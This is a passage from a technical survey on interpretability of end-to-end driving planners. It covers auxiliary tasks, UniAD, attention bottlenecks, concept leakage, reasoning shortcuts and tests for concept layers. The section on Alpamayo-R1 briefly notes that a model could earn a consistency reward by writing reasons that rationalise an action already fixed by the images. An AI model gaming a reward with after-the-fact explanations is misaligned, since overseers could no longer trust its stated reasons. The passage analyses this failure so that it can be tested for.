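$$S \leftarrow \frac{7S + S_c}{8}.$$

As in DA-WAM, the road and collision predictions do not enter this choice.

### Conflicting gradients and badly chosen weights

Two tasks conflict when changing the hidden layer to improve one makes the other worse. Tracking, for example, requires the layer to record every parked car in view, including those that don't affect the path. A large layer may have room for all of them, but a small one may lose detail that the planner needs.

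Take a hidden layer with two values, and suppose that in one scene the planning gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the auxiliary gradient is $(-2, 2)$. Their dot product is negative, so they conflict. A small training step of size $\eta$ against the combined gradient changes the planning loss by about $-\eta(1 - 2\lambda)$ and the auxiliary loss by about $-\eta(8\lambda - 2)$:

| Weight $\lambda$ | Change in planning loss | Change in auxiliary loss |
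|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $-0.8\eta$ | $+1.2\eta$ |
| 0.4 | $-0.2\eta$ | $-1.2\eta$ |
| 1 | $+1.0\eta$ | $-6.0\eta$ |

Both losses fall only if $\lambda$ lies between 0.25 and 0.5. In real training the gradients differ from scene to scene and change as the network learns, so no fixed weight is right all the time.

A developer can detect a bad weight by plotting each loss separately on held-out recordings and comparing it with a planner trained at $\lambda = 0$. If the weight is too high, the auxiliary loss becomes very low while the planning loss settles above the comparison planner's. If it is too low, the planning loss hardly differs from the comparison planner's, and the auxiliary head does little better than one whose gradient never reaches the encoder. The total loss is unsuitable for this check because it rises with $\lambda$ even when neither prediction changes.

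The auxiliary loss needs a reference value too. If 95% of candidate positions lie on the road, a head can reduce its cross-entropy loss from 0.69 to 0.20 by always outputting 0.95 instead of 0.5, without learning anything about the road in any particular scene.

### UniAD's chain of tasks

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*, introduced UniAD, which arranges its auxiliary tasks in a chain:

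1. An encoder combines images from several cameras into a top-down grid of features.
2. A tracking module produces a vector for each detected road user, plus one for the car itself.
3. A mapping module produces vectors for lanes, dividers and crossings.
4. A forecasting module combines these vectors and predicts several possible paths for each road user. It also updates the car's own vector.
5. An occupancy module predicts which parts of the grid other road users will occupy at each future moment.
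6. The planner takes the car's vector, adds a command to turn left, turn right or go forward, collects more information from the top-down grid and outputs a path.

An engineer can display UniAD's tracked objects, lanes and forecasts, but the planner doesn't receive them in that readable form. It receives the car's vector, which may contain anything that was useful in training, and it has direct access to the grid. The readable outputs are therefore not a bottleneck, even though UniAD looks a lot like a modular system.

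The occupancy map is an exception. While the car drives, an optimiser shifts the planned path $\hat{\tau}$ away from places that the map marks as occupied, by minimising

$$\lambda_{\text{coord}} \lVert \tau - \hat{\tau} \rVert_2 + \lambda_{\text{obs}} \sum_t D(\tau_t, \hat{O}^t),$$

where $D$ is large near occupied cells of the predicted map $\hat{O}^t$. An engineer could erase the stationary vehicle from this map and see how far the final path moves. That would reveal the effect of the correction, but not why the planner proposed $\hat{\tau}$ in the first place.

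Hu and colleagues trained versions of the network with different tasks on nuScenes:

| Version | Average distance from human path (m) | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.131 | 0.773 |
| All tasks, separate heads on a shared encoder | 1.154 | 0.941 |
| Chain without occupancy | 1.014 | 0.717 |
| Full chain | 1.004 | 0.430 |

Giving the extra tasks separate heads made planning slightly worse than leaving those tasks out. Tasks that share a network can harm one another, which Hu and colleagues call negative transfer. Arranging the same tasks in a chain made planning better, so the benefit depends on how the planner receives the information and not only on the labels. The perception tasks lost very little, and the tracking score improved from 0.348 when the network learned tracking alone to 0.358 in the full chain.

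Adding occupancy produced the largest drop in the collision rate, from 0.717% to 0.430%, but it isn't clear that this came from shaping the hidden layers. The occupancy map is also used to correct the path, and the version without a map can't make that correction. In a separate comparison, the correction alone cut the collision rate from 0.73% to 0.53%, averaged over the values at one, two and three seconds, and moved the path slightly further from the human's. It could therefore account for much of the drop.

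Hu and colleagues also found training more stable when they trained tracking and mapping for six epochs, or passes through the data, before training everything together for another 20. This is probably because a planner trained from the start would have to learn from vectors that don't yet encode where anything is.

The paper also describes scenes in which the tracking module fails to detect objects but the planned path remains reasonable. It presents this as a strength of the design, which it is for driving. But the planner evidently used information that was missing from the list of tracked objects, so someone watching the display can't rely on that list to show everything that influenced the path.

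*End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) notes that all these numbers come from open-loop tests. In the closed-loop Bench2Drive results that Wang and colleagues list, UniAD completes 16.36% of routes, while TCP, an earlier planner that combines a predicted path with direct control commands, completes 30.00%. The planners differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to the auxiliary tasks, but UniAD's low collision rate on recorded drives clearly did not carry over to the simulator.

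Later designs dropped the strict order. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes PARA-Drive as fully parallel, with the planner running alongside the other tasks instead of after them. In a more parallel design, more of an auxiliary task's benefit has to come through the shared layers.

### Readable but unused

A low auxiliary loss doesn't show that the planner uses the labelled property, as the example of network B and the loading-bay sign illustrated. We can state this problem exactly using a hidden layer with only two values.

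Let $v$ be 1 if a stationary vehicle blocks the lane and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ be 1 if there is a loading-bay sign at the kerb and 0 otherwise. The encoder computes $\mathbf{h} = (v, s)$. The auxiliary head outputs $h_1$ as its prediction of $v$, and the planner brakes when $h_2 = 1$. Suppose the sign appears in exactly those training recordings that contain a stationary vehicle, and the human brakes for the vehicle. Then both losses are zero, even though the planner ignores the vehicle. Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 100 wouldn't help, because the auxiliary loss it multiplies is already zero.

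The fault appears only when the vehicle and the sign occur separately:

| Scene | Head reports a vehicle | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and sign | yes | yes |
| Vehicle, no sign | yes | no |
| Sign, no vehicle | no | yes |
| Neither | no | no |

In the second row the car drives into a vehicle that its own display shows correctly.

The same holds for larger layers. Suppose the head computes $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{h}$, where $\mathbf{u}$ has length 1, and the planner's braking signal is $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h}$. Moving $\mathbf{h}$ by $\delta$ along $\mathbf{u}$ changes the head's output by $\delta$ and the braking signal by $\delta\,(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{u})$. In the example, $\mathbf{u} = (1, 0)$ and $\mathbf{w} = (0, 1)$, so the braking signal doesn't change. The auxiliary loss depends on $\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{h}$ and doesn't constrain $\mathbf{w}$.

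An auxiliary task can still make the right solution easier to learn. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recordings show a stationary vehicle without a sign. A planner that relies on the sign gets those 50 wrong, and training can correct these errors by giving weight to $h_1$, which already represents the vehicle because the encoder was trained on the auxiliary labels. Without those labels, the encoder might have to learn to detect stationary vehicles from the braking errors in those 50 recordings alone.

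### Limiting information without naming it

Another way to keep the sign out of the decision is to reduce how much information reaches the planner, in the hope that irrelevant details get lost first. Kim and Bansal (2020), in *Attentional Bottleneck*, applied this idea to ChauffeurNet, a planner that takes top-down drawings of the road, the route, the traffic lights and other road users. An encoder turns the drawings into a grid of 50 by 50 cells, each with a vector $\mathbf{f}_i$ of 128 values. The network assigns each cell an attention weight $\alpha_i$, with all the weights adding up to 1, and compresses the grid into a single vector:

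$$\mathbf{z} = \sum_i g\big([\alpha_i \mathbf{f}_i;\, \mathbf{v}_i]\big).$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_i$ encodes the cell's position and $g$ is a small network. Because 320,000 values have to fit into one vector, training favours attention weights that concentrate on the few cells most useful for predicting the path. Engineers can view the weights as a heat map.

There is no label for what $\mathbf{z}$ should contain. A bright spot on the stationary vehicle shows that information from that cell reached the planner, but not whether it was the vehicle's speed, its size or just the fact that something is there. The spot's location isn't perfectly reliable either, because the encoder's large receptive field makes each cell's vector also depend on a wide area around it. A nearby sign could therefore influence the plan through the vehicle's cell.

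Kim and Bansal gave the planner the road map and other dense inputs through a separate branch that bypasses the bottleneck, because when they forced the road layout through $\mathbf{z}$, either the attention spread over the whole map or the driving got worse. This works because ChauffeurNet receives its inputs as separate drawings. They consider the same split infeasible for networks that start from camera images, where road and vehicles are mixed in neighbouring pixels. Most of the models discussed so far are of this kind.

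Kim and Bansal trained on more than 26 million examples, or about 60 days of driving. Adding ordinary attention to ChauffeurNet increased its path error and produced heat maps that highlighted nearly everything of possible interest. The bottleneck version had slightly lower path error than the original planner, and its heat maps were much more concentrated. They measured concentration by the entropy of the cells' weights, $-\sum_i \alpha_i \log \alpha_i$, which is 0 if one cell has all the weight and about 7.8 if all 2,500 cells share it equally. Encoding the cells' positions made the maps sharper but the paths slightly less accurate.

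The researchers also edited the inputs. When they removed the vehicles ahead in one scene, the attention moved to a stop sign. When they turned a red light green in another, it moved to the vehicles ahead. Both changes make sense, but at some junctions the heat map gave little weight to the lanes with oncoming traffic. Kim and Bansal note that either the planner neglected those lanes or the map was a poor explanation of the planner, and it's impossible to tell which from the heat map alone.

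An auxiliary task can interfere with a bottleneck like this one. Predicting where every other road user will go helps ChauffeurNet drive, but it requires attention to all of them, so the heat map would no longer show which ones matter for the car's path. Kim and Bansal solved this by adding a second encoder branch for moving objects, with its own attention. The prediction task uses this branch's features, which also feed into the bottleneck. Joint training improved every measure they used, including the sparsity of the map.

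### Explaining a planner that is already trained

A network can also learn to produce sentences as an additional task, but this shapes the planner only if the loss from the sentences reaches the planner's hidden layers. *Hint-AD* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024) first trains a planner, either UniAD or the faster VAD, and then freezes it, so the loss doesn't change those layers. A language model, LLaMA-2, turns the planner's internal vectors for tracked objects, forecasts and the planned path into text. Only the parts connecting the two networks are trained at this stage, so the text can't improve or damage the driving.

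Ding and colleagues compare the text with the planner's own predictions and not with the real scene. This is the right comparison for an explanation. If the planner missed a cyclist, an accurate account of the planner should leave the cyclist out as well. To teach this, they generate questions during training about what the planner has just computed, such as how many cars it detected, where a particular car is, how fast it is moving and where the planned path leads. They then measured the mismatch for this version and for one that generates text without the planner's internal outputs:

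| Mismatch between text and planner | With internal outputs | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Number of objects per class | 2.36 | 5.82 |
| Position of an object (m) | 1.22 | 10.01 |
| Velocity of an object (m/s) | 0.51 | 1.98 |
| Planned position after two seconds (m) | 2.98 | 10.12 |

The improvement is large, but a 3 m mismatch in the planned position is still too much for checking a manoeuvre. In UniAD's published results, its planned position after two seconds is only 0.96 m from the human driver's, so a recording of the human's driving is a better guide to UniAD's plan than the text is.

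The table also covers only quantities. The language model learned to give reasons, such as passing a slow car, from five annotators who watched the nuScenes videos and wrote down potential reasons for the driver's behaviour. GPT-4V then varied the wording. An explanation can match these annotations perfectly even if UniAD planned the manoeuvre for a different reason. The explanation also comes too late to affect the plan. On one of the graphics cards tested, UniAD took 0.27 seconds and generating the text took another 0.62 seconds.

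*ALN-P3* (2025) connects the driving model and the language model more closely. It aligns them in perception, prediction and planning through co-distillation, in which networks learn from each other during training.

### Reasons written before the path

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a driving model from the chipmaker NVIDIA, writes its reason first and then generates the path. It treats images, past motion, reason and path as one sequence and generates each part from everything before it. With $o$ for the images and past motion, $r$ for the reason and $\tau$ for the path, this amounts to

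$$p(r, \tau \mid o) = p(r \mid o)\; p(\tau \mid o, r).$$

The reason can now influence the path, unlike in Hint-AD. But the path also depends directly on $o$, so the model could compute the path from the images without using the sentence.

The training data links each driving decision to evidence that was visible beforehand. According to the NVIDIA team, earlier datasets often contained vague advice to be cautious, or reasons based on events that hadn't happened yet, because the labelling process used the whole video. After learning from the new examples, the model is trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. A separate reasoning model grades the reasons, and the model also earns a reward when its reason matches its path.

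This last stage improved the graded quality of the reasons by 45% and their consistency with the path by 37%. Because these gains are relative, readers can't tell from them how often the reasons and path still disagree. A 37% gain raises a score of 0.5 to 0.69, but a score of 0.7 to 0.96. Compared with a version that outputs only a path, Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases. In closed-loop simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters.

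Neither result shows that the written reason determines the path. The planning gains could come from the reason the model writes while driving, or from training on reasons, which changes the hidden layers as any auxiliary task does. If the images already determine that the car will brake, the model can earn the consistency reward by writing a sentence that matches that action. Kim and Bansal made this objection to written explanations in general, which they think are often rationalisations after the fact.

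A direct test would keep the images fixed and replace the sentence. If "stop for the stationary vehicle" becomes "the lane is clear" and the path stays the same, the sentence did not determine it. Removing the sentence would show how much of the 12% gain depends on writing it. Both tests need a control that rewords the sentence without changing its meaning, because any unfamiliar text might change the path slightly.

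Even if replacing the sentence changed the path, the sentence would not be a labelled hidden layer, because it consists of text tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model outputs and then receives back as inputs. The hidden vectors the model computes for each token have no labels. The vector for "vehicle" can also carry information from the images, including the loading-bay sign, and the part of the network that generates the path can use that information. A concept bottleneck would have to give that part only the words, and "stop for the stationary vehicle" doesn't include the distance at which to stop.

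## Testing whether the layer means what its labels say

A concept value in a bottleneck can leak information, meaning it carries more than its label describes, as the hidden vector for "vehicle" can in Alpamayo-R1. A value labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" may also track something else instead of a stopped vehicle while the car still chooses the right action. This is called a reasoning shortcut. Neither failure necessarily lowers a driving score, so a developer needs separate tests to detect them.

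### How one number carries two facts

Suppose a concept classifier gives these values for "approaching stopped vehicle":

| Scene | Value | Rounded |
|---|---|---|
| No vehicle, no loading-bay sign | 0.02 | 0 |
| Sign only | 0.10 | 0 |
| Vehicle only | 0.90 | 1 |
| Vehicle and sign | 0.98 | 1 |

Every value is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept's accuracy is 100%. But the planner receives the exact number, which also encodes whether there is a sign. If the planner brakes at 0.10 and 0.98 and drives on at the other two values, it is responding only to the sign.

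The concept loss does little to prevent the network from encoding the sign in its confidence. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a correct answer has a loss of 0.02 at a confidence of 0.98 and 0.11 at 0.90. If the concept loss has a weight of 0.1 in joint training, encoding the sign adds less than 0.01 to the total loss per scene. Training will therefore favor encoding it whenever that reduces the loss for predicting the driver's path by a larger amount.

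Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, measured the effect on the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues had used. They trained models with only one of the ten concepts in the bottleneck and compared them with a model that received the radiologists' true score for the same concept. The table shows the error in the arthritis grade:

| Model | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
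|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With joint training, a single concept predicted the grade almost as well as all ten did, and much better than the concept's true value could. The concept's unit must have been carrying other information about the grade.

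### Leakage without joint training

Margeloiu and colleagues argue that sequential training avoids the problem because the concept classifier never receives the output loss. But in their results, the sequential models matched or beat the true value for all ten concepts, which is odd for models that can only estimate that value.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digit images and trained a network to output two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer for both was always no. They then froze that network and trained another to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept values. The true labels would give 50% accuracy, but the predicted values gave 69%.

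This works because a continuous value varies with how closely an image resembles a 4, even among digits that aren't fours. In a car, the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" might be 0.2 when a lorry is parked on the hard shoulder and 0.01 when the road is empty. The planner can use that difference even though both values mean "no".

A missing concept makes leakage worse. In another of their experiments, the task was to decide whether at least two of three unrelated facts were true, and the bottleneck had labelled units for only two of the facts. When exactly one of those two is true, which happens half the time, the third decides the answer, so a model using only those two facts can be right at most 75% of the time. The jointly trained bottleneck was right more than 90% of the time. Each of its two units also helped to predict the missing fact. Adding a spare unlabelled unit didn't fix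 this, because the unit didn't consistently represent the missing fact from one training run to the next.

A planner with no "left lane free" concept could still learn to overtake by encoding whether the lane is free in the decimals of its "obstacle ahead" value. It would then drive better than its labeled concepts should allow, and an engineer reading the display could not tell how.

### Remedies and their costs

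The simplest remedy is to round every value to 0 or 1 before it reaches the planner. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) holds that leakage is then impossible by definition, provided the concepts are trained separately. Mahinpei and colleagues are less optimistic. They labelled digit images with meaningless yes-or-no concepts, each recording which side of a random boundary an image fell on, and tried to predict whether the digit was even:

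| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from 0-or-1 values | Accuracy from continuous values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The disagreement is mostly about definitions. A correct 0-or-1 value contains nothing beyond its own label, but a hundred labels together can describe much of an image. Rounding is therefore most useful when there are few labels. It can also fail if the classifier makes systematic mistakes. For example, a "cyclist" value that is wrong only in deep shadow gives the planner information about shadows.

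Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. A planner should slow down for a 40% chance of a pedestrian, but rounding turns 0.4 into 0. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) runs the concept network several times with random parts switched off, rounds the values each time and averages the results. On artificial data whose concepts were irrelevant to the answer, accuracy fell to about 50%, as it should, while the accuracy of an ordinary continuous bottleneck remained high. The method kept its advantage on tasks where uncertainty about the concepts mattered. The repeated runs would take extra computing time in a car.

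*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) keeps the units' values continuous but adds a training penalty for any information a unit carries that is irrelevant to its concept. If the vocabulary is incomplete, removing that information will presumably make the car drive worse, because the leaked information was making up for the missing concepts.

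*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues in favor of leakage. Even a developer who wants to remove it can learn from measuring it first. Mahinpei and colleagues point out that if continuous values predict the answer much better than rounded ones, the vocabulary may be irrelevant or too coarse for the task. None of these leakage experiments involved driving.

### Right action, wrong concept

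Reasoning shortcuts are easiest to study in neuro-symbolic models, in which a network extracts concepts and fixed, hand-written rules turn them into an action. Developers often train these models on action labels alone and hope the rules will force the concepts to have their intended meanings. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) shows why this often fails.

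Take the rule "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". Write each scene as a pair, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, so that (1, 0) is a red light without a pedestrian. The network reports a pair of its own, and the rule computes the action from that:

| True scene (red light, pedestrian) | Correct action | Reported pairs that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | go | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | stop | (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
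| (0, 1) | stop | (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | stop | (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |

The empty scene has only one acceptable report, and each of the others has three. That makes $1 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ mappings from scenes to reports that get every action right, out of $4^4 = 256$ possible mappings. Only one of the 27 is the intended one. In general, if $\alpha$ is a mapping and $\beta$ is the rule, the number of mappings that fit is

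$$\sum_{\alpha} \prod_{g} \mathbb{1}\big[\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)\big],$$

where $g$ runs over the scenes that occur in training and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two actions agree.

One of the unintended mappings swaps red lights and pedestrians, which leaves the rule unchanged. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries like this one. Another mapping labels every hazard as a red light. More recordings of the same four scenes can't rule out either mapping, because both already have a perfect training score.

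A network that reports pedestrians as red lights can still drive a car correctly, because the car should stop for both. The mistake becomes dangerous when the same concepts are reused for a different task. Marconato and colleagues give the example of an autonomous ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, and with this network it would drive into pedestrians.

### What separate extractors and concept labels change

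Suppose each concept has its own extractor, and the red-light extractor sees only the traffic light while the pedestrian extractor sees only the pedestrian. The empty scene forces both extractors to output 0 when their object is absent. The scene with only a red light forces the red-light extractor to output 1, since nothing else could stop the car, and the scene with only a pedestrian likewise forces the pedestrian extractor to output 1. Together, these scenes rule out every mapping except the intended one.

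This argument holds only if the training data includes scenes in which each hazard appears alone. If every red light comes with a pedestrian, the red-light extractor can always output 0 without causing a wrong action. In tasks with digits and simple logic, Marconato and colleagues found that separate extractors reduced the share of models with shortcuts from 83–100% to zero when the training data covered every combination. When the data covered only 16 of 100 digit pairs, models with separate extractors still got most sums right (F1 scores of 85% to 99%) but recognised almost none of the digits (F1 below 1%). Driving also requires something to locate the traffic light before an extractor can look at the light alone.

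Labelling the concepts directly works more reliably. If red lights have labels in all four scenes, the network must report the first value correctly, and the count falls to four:

| True scene | Reports that fit the action and the red-light label |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) or (1, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) or (1, 1) |

The remaining errors all concern pedestrians at red lights, which the ambulance must handle correctly. Labelling both concepts in every scene leaves only the intended mapping, while labelling them only in scenes with a red light and no pedestrian leaves nine possible mappings.

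Training on another task with a different rule can also help the layer's concepts match their labels. In tests with digits, the concept F1 score was about 0% for models trained on sums alone and 98% or more for models trained on both sums and products. A driving equivalent would be a manoeuvre for which pedestrians and red lights require different actions.

### Shortcuts on driving images

Marconato and colleagues also tested BDD-OIA, the dataset of busy street scenes from Xu and colleagues. They used DeepProbLog, a neuro-symbolic model that guarantees its actions follow the written rules:

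| Training | Action F1 | Concept F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Action labels | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Action labels and a penalty that spreads out concept values | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Action and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Concept labels only, with rules applied afterwards | 64.8 | 60.3 |

A developer who judged the versions only by their actions would reject both versions with good concepts. For some actions, the model trained on action labels output the same combination of concepts whatever the scene contained. Training with concept labels still gave a concept score of only about 60, partly because annotators had often marked the concepts needed for turning left as absent when they were present.

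BDD-OIA can't show what happens when the rules change, because nobody can control which combinations of concepts it contains. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, therefore built rsbench, which includes SDD-OIA, a replacement with computer-generated street scenes. They trained five kinds of model and tested them under both the normal rules and the ambulance's emergency rules. All values are F1 scores:

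| Model | Actions | Concepts | Actions under emergency rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary network | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| CLIP | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.81 |

Logic Tensor Networks, another neuro-symbolic model, enforces its rules approximately. The researchers gave the bottleneck concept labels for about 700 examples. The ordinary network and CLIP have no concept layer, so the researchers extracted concepts from the hidden layers of both afterwards, which adds noise to the concept scores.

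The ordinary network chose actions best under the normal rules but lost half its score under the emergency rules. The bottleneck had the best concept score but the worst action score in both tests, and Bortolotti and colleagues attribute its poor action choices to its simple linear decision layer. CLIP adapted best despite having the worst concept score, so the table doesn't show that better concepts make a model adapt better. Both driving studies judge choices such as "stop" or "turn left" from still images, and neither tests a planner's path.

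For small sets of rules, rsbench includes a program that counts shortcuts before training. A rule that requires three concepts to be true at once has 6 possible mappings if the data contains every combination, but can have as many as 336 if there is only one training example. The program doesn't work for BDD-OIA, but a developer can write out the rules for a few safety-critical concepts and count by hand, as above.

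### Precision and recall for each concept

A developer with a trained planner can use five tests to look for both failures. The order of the tests matters because interventions are informative only when the concepts are reasonably accurate.

The procedure starts with held-out recordings and correct labels for every concept. Suppose 50 of 10,000 scenes contain a nearby cyclist:

| | Network reports a cyclist | Network reports none |
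|---|---|---|
| Cyclist present | 5 | 45 |
| No cyclist | 5 | 9,945 |

The network's accuracy is 99.5%, even though it finds only 5 of the 50 cyclists (10% recall) and half of its reports are false alarms (50% precision). A single figure for all concepts, like the ones published for CW-Net, can't show this kind of failure.

Rare concepts also need enough test examples. If a network detects all 20 cyclists in a test set, its true recall could still be as low as 86%, since $0.86^{20}$ is about 0.05. Tabulating the combinations of concepts the network predicts for each true combination also helps. If many different scenes produce the same prediction, the network has merged concepts that should be separate.

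### Scenes where linked concepts separate

Next, the developer takes concepts that usually appear together and tests them in scenes where only one is present. Suppose 900 of 1,000 pedestrians in the recordings are at red lights and 100 are elsewhere. A network finds 855 of those at red lights and 30 of the others. Its overall recall is 88.5%, but its recall away from red lights is only 30%, so it is probably using the light as evidence of a pedestrian.

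The reverse error is detecting a pedestrian at a red light when nobody is there. If the recordings contain too few scenes with only a pedestrian or only a red light, the developer can create them in a simulator or by editing images.

Heat maps of the pixels that influence a concept are a weaker test. When Margeloiu and colleagues made them for bird photographs, the maps showed that "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird and "leg color" didn't depend on the leg. They caution that the mapping methods may be unsuitable. The labels could also be responsible. All birds of a species share the same labels, so any feature that identifies the species also predicts the colour of its legs.

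### Replacing continuous values by 0 or 1

The developer rounds each concept value to 0 or 1, retrains the decision part on the rounded values, and compares its driving with the original's. Retraining is necessary because a decision part trained on values such as 0.7 may handle exact zeros and ones badly for reasons unrelated to leakage. A large drop in driving quality after retraining suggests that the decimals contained information the decision part needed.

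The extra information in unrounded concept values could be legitimate, because a planner may need to represent degrees, such as how slow a path is, as well as uncertainty. If only five yes-or-no concepts differ between CW-Net's 146 candidate trajectories, those concepts allow at most 32 combinations, so many candidates would receive identical scores. Rounding only the concepts that describe the scene, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", avoids most of these ties.

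A more specific check is to collect scenes with the same true concept labels, some with a loading-bay sign and some without, and train a small model to detect the sign from the concept values. If the model does clearly better than guessing, the values contain information about the sign. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* applies the same idea to pairs of concepts. Because some concepts are related, it measures how well their true labels predict each other and counts only the additional predictive power of the learned values as leakage.

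### Setting a concept by hand

If the values have passed the earlier tests, the developer sets one of them by hand and checks the planned path. Raising "approaching stopped vehicle" on an empty road should make the car slow down, and lowering it behind a real stopped vehicle should make the car continue, unless another concept makes it stop. The layer fails the test if the path never changes or changes in the wrong direction. Correcting a wrong value should also improve the path on average. If it makes the path worse, the planner has learned to use that value for something other than what its label says.

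When a test changes one concept, related concepts have to change with it. Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes (2026), in *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that switching off "animal" in an ordinary image classifier leaves "dog" switched on. In a planner, setting "vehicle ahead" to 0 while "approaching stopped vehicle" stays at 0.9 creates an input that could never occur on the road, so the resulting path is hard to interpret. Their method, tested on ordinary photographs, automatically switches off the more specific concepts when a general one is switched off.

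A planner with a reasoning shortcut can pass this test. If a network has swapped red lights and pedestrians, setting "red light" to 1 still stops the car. The tests on separated scenes are therefore still necessary even when every change made by hand has the right effect.

### Changing the weather or the location

Finally, the developer repeats the tests in rain, at night and in a city that was not in the training data, measuring both concept accuracy and driving quality. If recall for pedestrians and driving quality both fall, the network is probably bad at detecting pedestrians in those conditions. If recall falls but the car still drives well around pedestrians, the network must be getting the information some other way, and the display can't be trusted. If the concepts stay accurate but the driving gets worse, the new location may require a concept the vocabulary lacks, such as tram tracks.

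A planner that passes in one city may have learned cues that happen to work there. If crossings in the training city always have yellow markings, what the layer labels "pedestrian crossing" may just be yellow paint. Testing in more cities can't completely rule this out, but cities that differ in known ways, such as road markings or traffic-light design, are more informative than similar ones.

### Checking concepts against pictures

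These tests can reveal that a concept is wrong without showing what the network has learned instead. The prototype model of Colamonaco and colleagues defines each concept through example pictures. The model converts each prototype into a picture and encodes it again from that picture, so a person inspecting the picture sees everything the network uses from the prototype.

Colamonaco and colleagues tested whether people could repair a model by checking its prototypes. They deliberately trained it on wrong concept labels for pairs of coloured digits, so some prototypes showed one digit but had the label of another. Removing the mislabelled prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. On photographs of faces, however, the model's concept accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 81.3% for an ordinary concept bottleneck. Using more prototypes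 improves accuracy but means people have more pictures to check. None of these experiments involved driving.

### Whether concepts help people decide

Even accurate concepts are of limited use if they don't help the people who see them. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 participants. One group judged whether emails were fraudulent, and another identified two species of sparrow. The model was right about eight of every ten items, and participants received different amounts of help from it:

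| Help from the model | Correct on emails | Correct on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Showing people the concepts along with the model's answer helped by only two to four percentage points more than showing the answer alone, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The concepts did help people notice mistakes in the email task. When the model's answer was wrong, participants who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer.

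About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did so. In the bird study, those who did were right 86% of the time, significantly more often than people who saw only the answer. Some of this difference may be because more motivated people chose to use the feature, although Bogani and colleagues found no comparable improvement among active users in the email study. They conclude that concept models help most when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise and people interact with them. Active users also rated the model lower on whether it could outperform a novice, perhaps because they had seen more of its mistakes.

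A safety driver can easily recognise a stopped vehicle or a cyclist, but has no time to change concept values and watch the planned path update. The closest condition in these studies is the one where people saw concepts but could not change them, but even they could study each email or bird before answering.

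## Leaving the layers unconstrained and inspecting them after training

A developer can also train a planner on the driving loss alone and examine its hidden layers afterwards. They can choose a property, such as the position of the vehicle ahead, and test whether a simple model can predict it from a layer's activations. Or they can automatically split the activations into recurring patterns and try to identify what each one represents.

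### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple model that predicts a chosen property from a finished network's hidden layer $\mathbf{h}$. If the property has several possible values, the probe gives value $k$ the probability

$$p(k \mid \mathbf{h}) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{h} + b_j}}.$$

Training the probe adjusts only $\mathbf{w}_k$ and $b_k$, not the network's weights. To check whether a planner represents stationary vehicles, an engineer labels recorded scenes, runs the planner on them and saves $\mathbf{h}$ for each one. The engineer then trains the probe on some of the scenes and tests it on the rest.

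The probe has to be simple because a large probe could learn to detect vehicles from whatever image detail the layer retains. A linear probe can only add up the hidden values with fixed weights, so if it succeeds, the planner must have already done most of the detection.

Even a simple probe needs a baseline, usually the same kind of probe trained on the raw input. Suppose a planner receives each vehicle's position and speed. A linear probe can estimate where a vehicle will be in one second from this input alone, by adding the distance it covers at its current speed to its current position. If a probe on a hidden layer predicts that position well, the layer may only be passing its input along. The hidden layer can't contain more information than the input, so an improvement over the baseline means that the network has made the information easier to read.

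### Why a successful probe doesn't show use

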